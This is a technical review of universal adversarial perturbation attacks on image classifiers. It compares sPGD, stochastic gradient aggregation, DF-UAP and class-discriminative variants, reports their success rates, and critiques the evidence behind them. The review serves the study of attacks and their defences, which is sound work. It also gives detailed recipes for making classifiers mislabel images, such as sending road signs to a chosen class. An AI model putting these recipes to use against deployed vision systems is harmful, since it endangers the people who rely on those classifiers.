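sPGD suits an attacker who has the classifier's weights, a few thousand images and little time. Averaging also has a cost, which the two-image example shows in miniature: each image gets less than its own gradient could give it. With thousands of images, many more of the gradients cancel.

How badly they conflict depends on the target and the images. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a narrower targeted attack that makes a classifier label images of one class as another, using a loss that raises the second class's score and lowers the first's. Turning one dog class into another was easier than turning perfume into a padlock. An attack on all images must use the same pattern for easy and hard starting classes. When Sun and colleagues ran sPGD as a targeted attack on six classifiers, its average success rate was 49.7%, with rates for individual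 classifiers ranging from 27.0% to 98.0%.

### What the sign throws away

The sign turns −0.8 and −0.001 into the same step. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures the distortion by the cosine of the angle between a gradient g and its sign. If no entry is zero, this is:

cosine = (sum of the absolute entries of g) / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

where n is the number of entries. For the mean gradient in the example, the cosine is 0.99 and the angle about 9 degrees, because its entries are all of similar size. For image A's gradient alone, in which one entry is much larger than the others, the cosine is 0.76 and the angle about 40 degrees.

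Although the signed step can point in a different direction from the gradient, it lowers the loss as much as possible when each pixel may move by at most α. This assumes that the gradient is exact and stays constant along the step, but a mini-batch gives only an estimate. An entry whose true average is close to zero can be positive in one batch and negative in the next, and taking the sign turns it into a full-sized step each time. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) treats the sign as the coarsest way to round a gradient, with one bit per entry, and proposes finer rounding that preserves more of the entries' relative sizes.

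The information lost by taking the sign adds up over several steps. Suppose the attacker in the example uses batches of one image. The step for A is (+α, −α, −α) and the step for B is (−α, −α, +α). If the gradients stay the same, the total is (0, −2α, 0), so pixels 1 and 3 don't change overall, even though A's gradient on pixel 1 was more than twice as large as B's. These two steps lower the combined loss by 1.2α, whereas the single step from the averaged gradient lowered it by 1.5α. Liu and colleagues call this cancellation "gradient vanishing". Their remedy, stochastic gradient aggregation, adds up several gradients before taking the sign.

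### Batch size and the number of images

The example suggests using larger batches. Liu and colleagues found that as the batch size grew, successive gradients pointed in more similar directions and the average fooling ratio rose, but very large batches lowered it again. They attribute the decline to overfitting to the training images and the attacked network. Another possible cause is that larger batches mean fewer steps if the number of passes stays the same. Twenty passes over 10,000 images give 800 steps with batches of 250 but 20 steps with a single batch of 10,000. Their experiment was non-targeted, so the best batch size may differ for a targeted attack.

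There is no standard batch size. Mummadi and colleagues used batches of 16 images on CIFAR-10, 10,000 on the ImageNet subset and 5 on Cityscapes.

The attack also needs enough images in total. In non-targeted tests on Inception v3, Shafahi and colleagues found that it became much stronger once there were more training images than classes (1,000 for ImageNet). On ResNet-152, Liu and colleagues found that the fooling ratio fell from 90.75% with 10,000 images to 23.44% with 500. Too few steps may again be part of the reason. If Liu and colleagues kept to 20 passes and batches of 250, the smaller set allowed only 40 steps. Shafahi and colleagues had raised the number of passes to 100 when they used 500 images.

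## Stochastic gradient aggregation, designed to avoid poor local optima

Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) is a variant of sPGD that takes a series of trial steps on a temporary copy of the perturbation before each update to the perturbation itself. It adds up the gradients from the trial steps and uses the total to choose that update. Liu and colleagues developed SGA in 2023 for non-targeted attacks, to get around a dilemma over batch size.

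### The dilemma over batch size

With small batches, signed steps can cancel out, the problem that Liu and colleagues call "gradient vanishing". They illustrate it with four entries from two successive gradients:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
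| Sum of the two gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Sign of that sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack is non-targeted, so each step is meant to raise the loss. In entries 1 and 4, a gradient of only −0.01 cancels one of 1.00 or 0.70, so the perturbation ends up where it started. Adding the gradients before taking the sign keeps all four directions.

A large batch also avoids the cancellation, but Liu and colleagues argue that large-batch attacks tend to get stuck in sharp local optima, where the perturbation works less well on new images.

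### Sharp and flat optima

A local optimum is a perturbation that no small change can improve, although a very different perturbation might be much better. For a targeted attack, it is a low point of the loss. It is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the perturbation changes, and flat if the loss rises slowly.

The difference between sharp and flat optima matters because the loss on new images is never quite the same function as the loss on the images used to build the perturbation. As an invented example, suppose the loss rises by 100u² at a distance u from a sharp optimum and by u² at the same distance from a flat one. If switching to new images shifts both optima by 0.1, the attacker's loss rises by 1 at the original sharp optimum and by 0.01 at the original flat one.

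The idea that large batches lead to sharp optima comes from research on training networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing 10% of the training data. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss, then divided the increase by one plus the loss at the centre. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, sharpness was about 9% with small batches and 925% with large ones. Both versions reached 99.99% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 89.24% with small batches and 87.26% with large ones.

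Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow minima, and that large-batch gradients are not noisy enough to do so. Test accuracy dropped at a batch size of about 500 for one network and 15,000 for another, so an attacker can't tell from their results which batch size is too large.

The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports a competing explanation: large-batch training does worse because it makes fewer updates. In the experiments it describes, the gap disappeared when researchers adjusted the number of updates. Liu and colleagues cite *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) in support of the sharp-optimum account, but that paper presents the account as other researchers' hypothesis, and the remedy in its title is longer training. The number of updates may also explain the results of Liu and colleagues' batch-size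 experiment.

It is also unclear how well the idea carries over from weights to perturbations. Many pixels reach the limit set by the budget, and the loss would often keep improving if they could change further. Such a perturbation is an optimum only because of the budget, so it need not lie at the bottom of a valley in the loss.

### The algorithm step by step

Liu and colleagues define only the non-targeted form. The same two changes that make sPGD targeted, replacing the label and reversing the step, give a targeted form of SGA. In the steps below, u is the temporary copy of the perturbation d, and G is the running sum of gradients:

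1. Start with d = 0.
2. Draw an outer batch of images. Set u = d and G = 0.
3. Draw a small inner batch from the outer batch. Compute g, the average over the inner batch of the gradient of L(f(x + u), t).
4. Add g to G, then move the copy: u ← Π( u − α · sign(g) ).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the copy has taken M steps.
6. Discard the copy and update the perturbation: d ← Π( d − α · sign(G) ).
7. Return to step 2 with the next outer batch, until the algorithm has made the chosen number of passes through the images.

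SGA differs from sPGD in the trial steps of step 4. If the copy never moved, every gradient would come from the same point, and G would be a multiple of the average gradient over the images drawn. Its sign would then be roughly the step that sPGD takes with the whole outer batch. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, sPGD uses batches of 250, the same size as SGA's outer batches, so it already averages the gradients before taking the sign. Both methods also take the same number of signed steps on d. The cancellation in the four-entry example therefore can't explain SGA's advantage over this version of sPGD.

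SGA adds information from points other than d. With a step size of 1 and a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel of the copy can cross its whole permitted range in 20 steps. On the larger networks, the copy takes 100 steps. G therefore combines gradients from a wide region around d.

Aggregating gradients can change the direction of a step. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 0.5 at d itself and averages −0.02 at the other 99 points. In a targeted attack, sPGD would lower the pixel because of the 0.5. But the sum of all 100 gradients is 0.5 − 1.98 = −1.48, so SGA raises it. SGA thus favours directions that reduce the loss across the region over those that reduce it at only one point, which could plausibly lead it to flat optima.

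This effect may be weaker in a targeted attack, where images lose influence on the gradient as the attack succeeds on them. If the trial steps succeed, the later gradients are small and G depends mostly on points close to d, which would make SGA behave more like sPGD. Liu and colleagues ran no targeted attacks, so the targeted success rates for SGA come from Sun and colleagues, who compared several methods on the same classifiers.

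### What the trial steps cost

For ResNet-152, Liu and colleagues used 10,000 images, outer batches of 250, inner batches of 10, and 100 trial steps per outer batch. Over 20 passes, that gives 800 updates of d. Each update needs 100 × 10 = 1,000 image gradients, so the full run needs 800,000. With the same 20 passes and batches of 250, sPGD needs 200,000.

The trial steps must also run one after another. SGA makes 80,000 backward passes with 10 images each, whereas sPGD makes 800 with 250 images each, and the larger batches suit a graphics processor better. In the supplement by Liu and colleagues, SGA took 73 minutes on VGG16, about 2.9 times as long as sPGD, which took 25. The settings were the same as for ResNet-152. They consider the extra time negligible because the attacker generates each perturbation only once.

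The settings vary between networks. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the inner batch is a single image and the copy takes 500 trial steps per outer batch. This halves the number of image gradients to 400,000 but raises the number of backward passes to the same total.

### Results with 10,000 images

Liu and colleagues built perturbations for five ImageNet networks, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. All their results are non-targeted fooling ratios. SGA averaged 95.93% on the networks it attacked directly. The next best method was AT-UAP, a 2022 method that combines universal and per-image attacks, with 94.88%. Liu and colleagues took AT-UAP's results from its original paper instead of running the method themselves.

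The 95.93% is for SGA with momentum. This is clear from a later comparison in the paper, where the momentum version has exactly the same score on every network. Without momentum, the average is 95.29%. The averages below, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results for each network, separate the two effects and add the results on networks that the attacker did not use:

| Method | Fooling ratio on the network used to build the perturbation | Fooling ratio on the other four networks |
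|---|---|---|
| sPGD | 92.8% | 56.1% |
| sPGD with momentum | 95.2% | 58.6% |
| AT-UAP | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| SGA with momentum | 95.9% | 63.9% |

On the network under direct attack, adding momentum to sPGD helps almost as much as switching to SGA and needs no extra gradients. sPGD with momentum also scores slightly higher than AT-UAP. SGA has a clearer advantage on other networks, where it beats sPGD with momentum by 3.4 percentage points even without using momentum.

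SGA didn't outperform sPGD in every setting. On GoogLeNet, the two were nearly tied at 90.64% and 90.70%. When Liu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on logits, SGA did worse than sPGD on that network, 86.54% to 88.88%. They report one figure per setting and no variation across repeated runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

They also built perturbations for two networks at once by averaging the losses of AlexNet and VGG16. Across those two networks and four others, the average fooling ratio was 74.10% with sPGD and 76.31% with SGA. Adding momentum to both methods widened the gap slightly, raising sPGD to 74.38% and SGA to 77.10%.

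### Results with 500 images

SGA's lead over sPGD is much larger when the attacker has few images. With 500 images, SGA's average fooling ratio on the networks it attacked directly was 78.60%, compared with 62.98% for sPGD and 65.57% for a generator.

Most of the gain came from the two networks on which sPGD did worst. SGA raised the fooling ratio from 23.44% to 52.12% on ResNet-152, and from 41.68% to 68.33% on GoogLeNet. On AlexNet, where sPGD already reached 92.35%, SGA added less than two points.

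Some of SGA's advantage may come from extra computation. If the settings were otherwise unchanged, each method updated d only 40 times, and SGA used two to four times as many image gradients for those updates. Liu and colleagues don't report running sPGD for more passes, which would show how much of the gap is due to its small number of steps.

### Testing the parts of the algorithm

Liu and colleagues checked whether SGA's advantage comes merely from computing more gradients. They compared it with a version they call perturbation aggregation, which keeps the temporary copy after the last trial step as the new perturbation. This version computes just as many gradients, but it takes the sign of each one separately instead of adding them up. It amounts to sPGD with very small batches.

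Gradient aggregation did markedly better than perturbation aggregation on VGG16, and the supplement shows the same result for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. This is the best evidence that adding gradients before taking the sign is useful. However, both versions used the same step size, and a small-batch attack with noisy gradients would normally benefit from smaller steps. With a step of 1 and a budget of 10, each noisy sign moves a pixel by a tenth of its budget. A fairer test would have tuned the step size for perturbation aggregation.

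They also tried inner batches of 2, 5, 10 and 20 images on VGG16, along with plain sPGD, and 10 images worked best. In another test, they varied the number of trial steps, which determines how often the algorithm uses each image in an outer batch. The fooling ratio peaked when it used each image four times on average and fell when it used them more often. So more computation doesn't always help, and an attacker has to tune two settings that sPGD doesn't have.

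Liu and colleagues chose different settings for different networks but kept sPGD's batch size at 250. They don't mention using a separate set of images to choose these settings. If they used the validation images, the comparison slightly favours SGA.

### Does SGA find flatter optima?

Liu and colleagues do not measure sharpness in the paper or its supplement. They infer that SGA escapes sharp optima from its perturbations' better performance on new images and on other networks.

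That inference is not fully supported, because they report fooling ratios only for the validation images. A flatter optimum should narrow the difference in fooling ratio between the images used to build the perturbation and new ones. If SGA's fooling ratio rose equally on both, the improvement would come from better optimisation rather than from a flatter optimum.

SGA improved on sPGD by 2.5 points on the network under direct attack and by 5.9 points on other networks. The larger gain on other networks may not be evidence for flatness, because sPGD already fooled the attacked network on 92.8% of images, which left little room for improvement. SGA eliminated about 35% of sPGD's failures on the attacked network, but only 13% on the others.

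Keskar and colleagues' test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could search a small box around each finished perturbation for the largest fall in loss for a non-targeted attack, or the largest rise for a targeted one, then compare SGA with sPGD. This search would take less computation than the original search over network weights, because a perturbation has 150,528 values while a network can have tens of millions of weights. It would also have to stay within the perturbation budget, since the attacker can't use perturbations outside it.

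Another way to test the theory is to make an attack seek flatness directly, as *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) does for per-image attacks by sampling points around the current example. It likens transfer to another network to a trained model's performance on new data, much as Liu and colleagues do. But a per-image attack only has to work on one image, so it avoids the conflict between images that makes universal gradients noisy.

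### Later methods with the same aim

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DM-UAP, a method that changes both the classifier and the images while building the perturbation. It first adjusts the network's weights and the images to lower the classification loss, which makes the images harder to misclassify. It then updates the perturbation to raise the loss on the adjusted network and images, and repeats both steps. This should keep the perturbation from depending on the exact weights or images.

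In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SGA had an average fooling ratio of 94.98% on the networks it attacked directly, almost the same as the 94.88% that Liu and colleagues quote for AT-UAP. With 500 images, SGA reached 77.9%, close to Liu and colleagues' figure, but AT-UAP reached 86.6% and DM-UAP 92.3%. Liu and colleagues had left AT-UAP out of their 500-image comparison. All of these attacks were non-targeted. Zhang and colleagues call the step that adjusts the images "targeted", but they didn't test DM-UAP with a target class.

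In *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SUAP, a method that moves the perturbation along the raw gradient at each step and adds a random pattern drawn from a normal distribution. They prove an upper limit on the gap between the average loss on the images used to build the perturbation and the average loss on new images. The limit falls quickly at first, then rises slowly towards a constant.

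A small gap doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because a perturbation that does nothing also has a small gap. The proof also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the pixels. It covers SUAP, not SGA, so it doesn't show that the noise in SGA's trial steps has the same benefit.

Jin and colleagues also criticise how many implementations handle black and white pixels. A black pixel can't get darker and a white one can't get brighter, so if an algorithm clips the perturbation to suit each image in turn, its value at a pixel that is black in one image and white in another can only settle at zero. SUAP averages the limits instead. With a budget of 10, a black pixel allows changes from 0 to 10 and a white one from −10 to 0, so if both are equally common at that position, the perturbation there may range from −5 to 5. The criticism doesn't apply to SGA as Liu and colleagues wrote it, because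 their pseudocode clips only to the budget.

SUAP's formula covers targeted attacks, since reversing the sign of the step size makes the update lower the loss. But the main paper gives no targeted success rates, and Jin and colleagues wrote their pseudocode for the non-targeted version.

Evolutionary search doesn't use gradients. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) keep a population of 50 candidate perturbations and score each by how many images in a batch of 64 it causes a network to misclassify, minus a penalty if the perturbation is too large. High-scoring candidates are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Each pixel value in a child comes from one of two parents, chosen at random, and the algorithm then replaces a few values in some children with random ones.

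Wang and colleagues also had a problem with noise. When they changed the batch every generation, a candidate that scored well on one batch often failed on the next. They settled on changing it every four generations, which gave the population time to adapt.

After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, their perturbation reduced that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, although the search had used neither network. However, the search seems to have shrunk the perturbation more than it strengthened its effect. In an example they show, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.7% over the 64 generations, while the perturbation's L2 norm fell from about 110 to about 40 in the method's own units.

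Wang and colleagues compare their method numerically only with an earlier evolutionary method, which reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% after 1,408 generations. Gradient methods appear to be much stronger. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests, sPGD cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 19.8%, although the two attacks limit perturbation size differently.

The evolutionary attack had no target class either, and adding one could be difficult. Random patterns already cause some misclassifications, so an untargeted search can compare its first candidates by how many they cause. But random patterns almost never move images into a chosen class. In Hirano and Takemoto's ImageNet tests, they did so less than 1% of the time. With batches of 64 images, most of the first candidates would score zero, which would leave no basis for ranking them. Scoring candidates by their average target-class probability would probably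 work better than counting successes.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a related attack that is targeted, although not against classifiers. Its universal perturbations make models that handle both images and text treat any picture as if it were a chosen target image. The paper also reports that noisy gradients made the universal attack unstable, and that averaging over several crops of the target image at each step steadied it.

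## The dominant-feature method: choosing the loss and the training images

The dominant-feature method, or DF-UAP, builds a targeted universal perturbation by ordinary mini-batch optimisation. It averages gradients as sPGD does, but uses a different loss and different training images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, designed it for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but not its training data. The name, which appears in the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues, refers to their explanation that the attack works because the perturbation contains features of the target class that dominate the features of the image.

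### The algorithm

The loop is the same as in sPGD, except that the Adam optimiser replaces the signed step. It starts from d = 0 and makes 1,000 updates, each using a batch of 32 random images. The learning rate is 0.005 and the L-infinity budget is 10/255.

This takes 32,000 image gradients, less than a sixth of the 200,000 that sPGD needed in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Adam divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A pixel therefore moves by nearly the full step each time if its gradient keeps the same sign, but barely moves if the sign changes from batch to batch. sPGD would take full-sized steps in both cases.

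To project, the pseudocode rescales the whole pattern, as Weng and colleagues' training loop does. With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, this turns (12, 6, −3) into (10, 5, −2.5), whereas clipping would give (10, 6, −3). Taken literally, the pseudocode also enlarges any pattern smaller than the budget.

### A loss that compares logits

The loss for one image is:

loss(x) = max( R − f_t(x + d), −κ )

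Here f_t is the target class's logit, R is the highest logit of any other class, and κ is a number the attacker chooses. R − f_t is positive until the target has the highest logit, then becomes negative. Once f_t exceeds R by κ, the loss stays at −κ and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues set κ to 10. They note that Carlini and Wagner clamped logits similarly, but to find the smallest perturbation that works on a single image.

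In this invented example, a classifier has three classes, and the two classes other than the target have logits of 10 and 8. The table gives the gradient with respect to the logits of the target, the class at 10 and the class at 8, in that order. A negative number means the attack raises that logit.

| Target's logit | Cross-entropy | Clamped loss | Clamped loss with R held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
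| 0 (far behind) | −1.00, 0.88, 0.12 | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| 13 (ahead by 3) | −0.05, 0.05, 0.01 | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| 22 (ahead by 12) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the target class's logit is far below the highest logit, all three losses raise it equally strongly. They differ most on an image that has just entered the target class. By then cross-entropy has almost stopped raising the target logit, but the clamped loss keeps raising it at full strength until it leads the next-highest logit by 10. The extra lead is a safety margin, because the perturbation will usually work less well on some new images than on those used to build it.

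Zhang and colleagues say the clamp balances the images in a batch. This matters mainly in comparison with a simpler loss that raises the target's logit without limit. Unlike cross-entropy, that loss keeps giving weight to images that are already classified as the target by a wide margin.

The last column shows the paper's preferred version. It uses R to decide when to stop but treats R as constant when computing the gradient, so the attack raises the target's logit without deliberately lowering the rival's. The paper avoids lowering the rival's logit because doing so might bring other classes into the optimisation and weaken the target's features. But success depends on the difference between the two logits. The gradient still favours a change that raises the logits for the target, "sea lion", and a similar class equally, even though this brings the image no closer to being classified as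 a sea lion.

### What the loss comparison found

Zhang and colleagues tested four losses with "sea lion" as the target, running each five times. These are the average targeted success rates, with the fooling ratio averaged over the five networks in the last column:

| Loss | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | Average | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.4% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 70.8% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 83.3% |
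| Target logit only, no clamp | 47.1% | 56.9% | 79.0% | 73.1% | 69.1% | 65.0% | 84.5% |
| Clamped | 57.6% | 57.9% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 71.4% | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Clamped, R held constant | 49.4% | 58.4% | 82.8% | 72.3% | 70.6% | 66.7% | 86.2% |

They conclude that holding R constant generally works best. This version does have the highest fooling ratio, or ties for it, on every network. But the ordinary clamped loss has higher targeted success on three of the five networks, including a lead of 8.2 points on AlexNet. The differences on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 are under a point, which is smaller than the variation between runs. So for an attacker who wants a particular class, the ordinary clamped loss looks at least as good as the version they used in their main experiments.

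The ordinary clamped loss also beat cross-entropy on all five networks, by 2.2 to 4.9 points. But the comparison covers only one target class, and Hirano and Takemoto's results showed that networks can rank targets differently.

### Four sets of training images

Zhang and colleagues built perturbations from ImageNet and from three kinds of proxy data: COCO and Pascal VOC, which are collections for detecting everyday objects, and Places365, a collection of scenes. They used eight target classes and tested every perturbation on ImageNet images. The average targeted success rates were:

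| Images used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 65.7% | 63.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% | 62.9% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 60.6% |

(The paper gives 75.1% for COCO on VGG16, but the eight results behind that average come to 73.9%.)

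On average, using proxy data lowered the attack's success rate by between one and four points. The results for each class, in the *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, vary more. With "fig" as the target on VGG19, the success rate was 74.4% with ImageNet, 76.5% with Pascal VOC, 51.6% with COCO and only 24.3% with Places365. The Places365 perturbation still changed the prediction on 94.3% of images, so most of them must have been assigned to a wrong class other than "fig".

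Proxy data also worked against classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On three of the four networks, all three proxy sets did slightly better than CIFAR-100's own training images.

### Why proxy data can be enough

The targeted loss uses only an image and the target class, so the image doesn't have to belong to any class the network knows. Given a photograph of a kitchen, an ImageNet classifier still returns 1,000 logits, and the attack can raise the one for "sea lion". Zhang and colleagues describe the training images as background noise that the target's features have to overcome.

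The background images do have to look like photographs, however. Zhang and colleagues also tried plain white images and random noise, and on VGG19 neither produced a targeted success rate above 0.1%. When they gave the network the white-background perturbation alone, "sea lion" had the highest logit, so the pattern worked by itself but almost never when added to a photograph. The network classified the random-noise perturbation alone as "zebra", perhaps because of its stripes. If photographs acted only as noise added to the perturbation, random noise should have been a better substitute for them.

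The number of images matters more with proxy data. On VGG16, these were the targeted success rates:

| Number of images | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| All | 82.6% | 83.5% |

Ten training images from ImageNet are much more useful than ten from Places365, but the difference disappears by 1,000 images. The paper doesn't explain why, and with only ten images, the result may depend heavily on which ones were drawn.

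### Why the non-targeted version needs the original data

For non-targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues turn the loss around:

loss(x) = max( f_y(x + d) − R, −κ )

Here y is the image's correct class and R is the highest logit of any other class. The attack lowers the correct class's logit until another class's logit exceeds it by κ. This time the gradient also passes through R, so the algorithm can find a convenient class by itself.

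This loss needs a correct class for every image, and a kitchen photo from Places365 may not belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They therefore say a non-targeted attack has to use the original training data. But the restriction comes from this particular loss, and an attacker could avoid it by replacing y with the class that the network predicts for the clean image, which requires no label.

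Later methods avoid labels by comparing the network's output before and after the attack. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe a loss based on cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. With ImageNet images, this loss gave an average fooling ratio of 94.2% on five networks, compared with 92.9% for the label-based version. *FG-UAP* (2022) applies the same idea to the features in a network's last layer. *Dominant Patterns* (2021) reports results for label-free attacks on proxy data separately from those for attacks that use labelled original data.

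The attacker can also run the targeted attack on proxy data and count every changed prediction as a success. With COCO images, this gave an average fooling ratio of 86.1% across the same five networks.

### The evidence for dominant features

To find out whether the image or the perturbation has more influence on the output, Zhang and colleagues run the network three times: on the image alone, on the perturbation alone, and on their sum. Each run gives a list of 1,000 logits. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the sum's logits and each of the other two lists:

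correlation(A, B) = covariance(A, B) / (standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B)

A value of 1 means the two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. On their account, the input with the higher correlation with the sum is the dominant one.

They first checked this measure on VGG19 with 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, adding the two images in each pair. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555, the network predicted a third class, so there was no dominant photograph to identify.

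The table shows results for three photographs from the supplement. The first number in each cell is the sum's correlation with the photograph, and the second is its correlation with the added pattern. The target was "sea lion" for the first two photographs and "fig" for the third.

| Added pattern | Lorikeet, VGG19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97, 0.21 | 0.97, 0.24 | 0.92, 0.56 |
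| Targeted universal | 0.06, 0.95 | −0.12, 0.91 | 0.10, 0.89 |
| Non-targeted universal | 0.14, 0.84 | −0.04, 0.76 | 0.25, 0.62 |
| Targeted per-image | 0.62, 0.25 | 0.69, 0.17 | 0.42, 0.37 |
| Non-targeted per-image | 0.95, −0.01 | 0.94, −0.11 | 0.98, 0.06 |

When a targeted universal perturbation is added to a photograph, the classifier's logits for the sum closely follow its logits for the perturbation alone and have almost no relationship to its logits for the photograph alone. Per-image perturbations don't show this pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a per-image perturbation forms features only in combination with its own image.

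They also examined a failed attack, in which a photograph of a pineapple was still classified as "pineapple" after they added a sea lion perturbation. The correlation was 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the perturbation. They conclude that some images have features strong enough to resist the attack.

### What the correlation establishes

The correlations show that the network's output on these perturbed photographs is close to its output on the perturbation alone. This is useful to know because an attack could in principle disrupt each image in a different way. However, there are several reasons to interpret this result cautiously.

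Some of the correlation arises because the attack is designed to make the target's logit very large, and one extreme value can raise a Pearson correlation by itself. Suppose that 999 logits are unrelated in the two lists, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the target's logit is 50 in one list and 100 in the other. The correlation is then 0.34. A value of 0.95 suggests that many other logits also move together, but it would be better to calculate the correlation without the target class. This would be easy to do with the analysis notebook in their code repository, *uap virtual data.pytorch*.

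The universal and per-image attacks also differed in strength. The universal perturbation raised the lorikeet image's "sea lion" probability to 100%, while the per-image perturbation raised it to 8.39%, just enough to make "sea lion" the top class. If the per-image attack had continued until it reached the same confidence, its perturbation might have looked more dominant.

Because logits are the network's last step, the correlation doesn't show where in the network the perturbation starts to dominate, which Sun and colleagues later investigated by measuring entropy in hidden layers. It also doesn't show whether the "features" are the ones the network uses to recognise real sea lions. In a shorter paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in places, writing that universal perturbations "behave like features".

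Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in other ways in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using sPGD to build targeted perturbations for a ResNet-18 with ten broad classes made from ImageNet. When they cut patches out of a perturbation and tested each one alone, the most effective patches were those that looked most like the target class. When they shifted a whole perturbation horizontally or vertically, it still worked on some images, whereas per-image perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. Both results support the view that a universal perturbation contains something recognisable that doesn't depend on the image.

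Their next experiment complicates this. They added a perturbation for a randomly chosen class to each training image and labelled the image as that class, so the perturbation was the only link between image and label. A new network trained on these images could recognise clean photographs only if the perturbations contained features that real members of the class share. It reached 74.5% accuracy on clean test images when trained with per-image perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing would give 10%.

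Universal perturbations contain some features that help to recognise real images, but far fewer than per-image perturbations do, even though they look more like the target to a person. The amount fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, with accuracy dropping from 57.4% when Park and colleagues built each one from 8 images to 34.3% with 16 and 21.8% with 32. Some of this decline could be due to the network memorising the few patterns it was repeatedly trained on. The evidence seems to support "dominant" better than "features of the target class", because the perturbation does override the image, but much of what it contains may be specific to the network under attack. DF-UAP's low targeted success on unrelated networks is consistent with this.

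### Disturbing only some classes

When an attack is defined by a loss and a batch of images, an attacker can change its goal by changing either one. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) did this in *CD-UAP* to make universal attacks harder to notice, since a classifier that gets everything wrong attracts attention. Their class-discriminative perturbation is designed to cause errors on images from a chosen group of classes while leaving predictions for other classes unchanged. The attacker still adds the same pattern to every image.

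The loss has two parts. For an image from the chosen group, it is:

max( f_c(x + d) − R, 0 )

where c is the class that the network predicts for the clean image and R is the highest other logit. This part reaches zero as soon as any other class catches up, so the attack is non-targeted. For all other images, the loss is the cross-entropy for class c, which keeps the prediction where it was. The algorithm adds the two parts together.

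Each batch takes half its images from the chosen group and half from the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested the importance of this split on CIFAR-100, with five chosen classes out of 100. The figures are falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training images | Chosen classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Half from each group | 48.8 | 17.3 |
| Random draw from all classes | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Random draw, chosen classes weighted 19 times as much | 48.2 | 19.4 |
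| Chosen classes only | 63.2 | 53.7 |

When images are drawn at random, those from the other classes outnumber those from the chosen classes by 19 to 1, and the attack has almost no effect. In the last row, a perturbation built from five classes did nearly as much harm to the other 95, so leaving the other classes out of training isn't enough to confine the damage.

The ImageNet experiments used a larger budget of 15/255 and targeted groups of three related classes. The best result was for aircraft on ResNet-152, where accuracy fell by 78.7 points for aircraft and 16.1 for everything else. For space objects on VGG16, the falls were 20.0 and 18.5, so the attack barely distinguished the targeted classes from the rest. Across all the ImageNet tests, the other classes lost between 12.9 and 20.4 points of accuracy, a large loss for an attack meant to be discreet.

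### Sending one class to another

In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also written in 2020, Benz, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose one source class and one target class. A double-targeted perturbation moves images from the source class into the target class, for example from "turn right ahead" to "turn left ahead", and is designed to keep images of other classes out of the target class.

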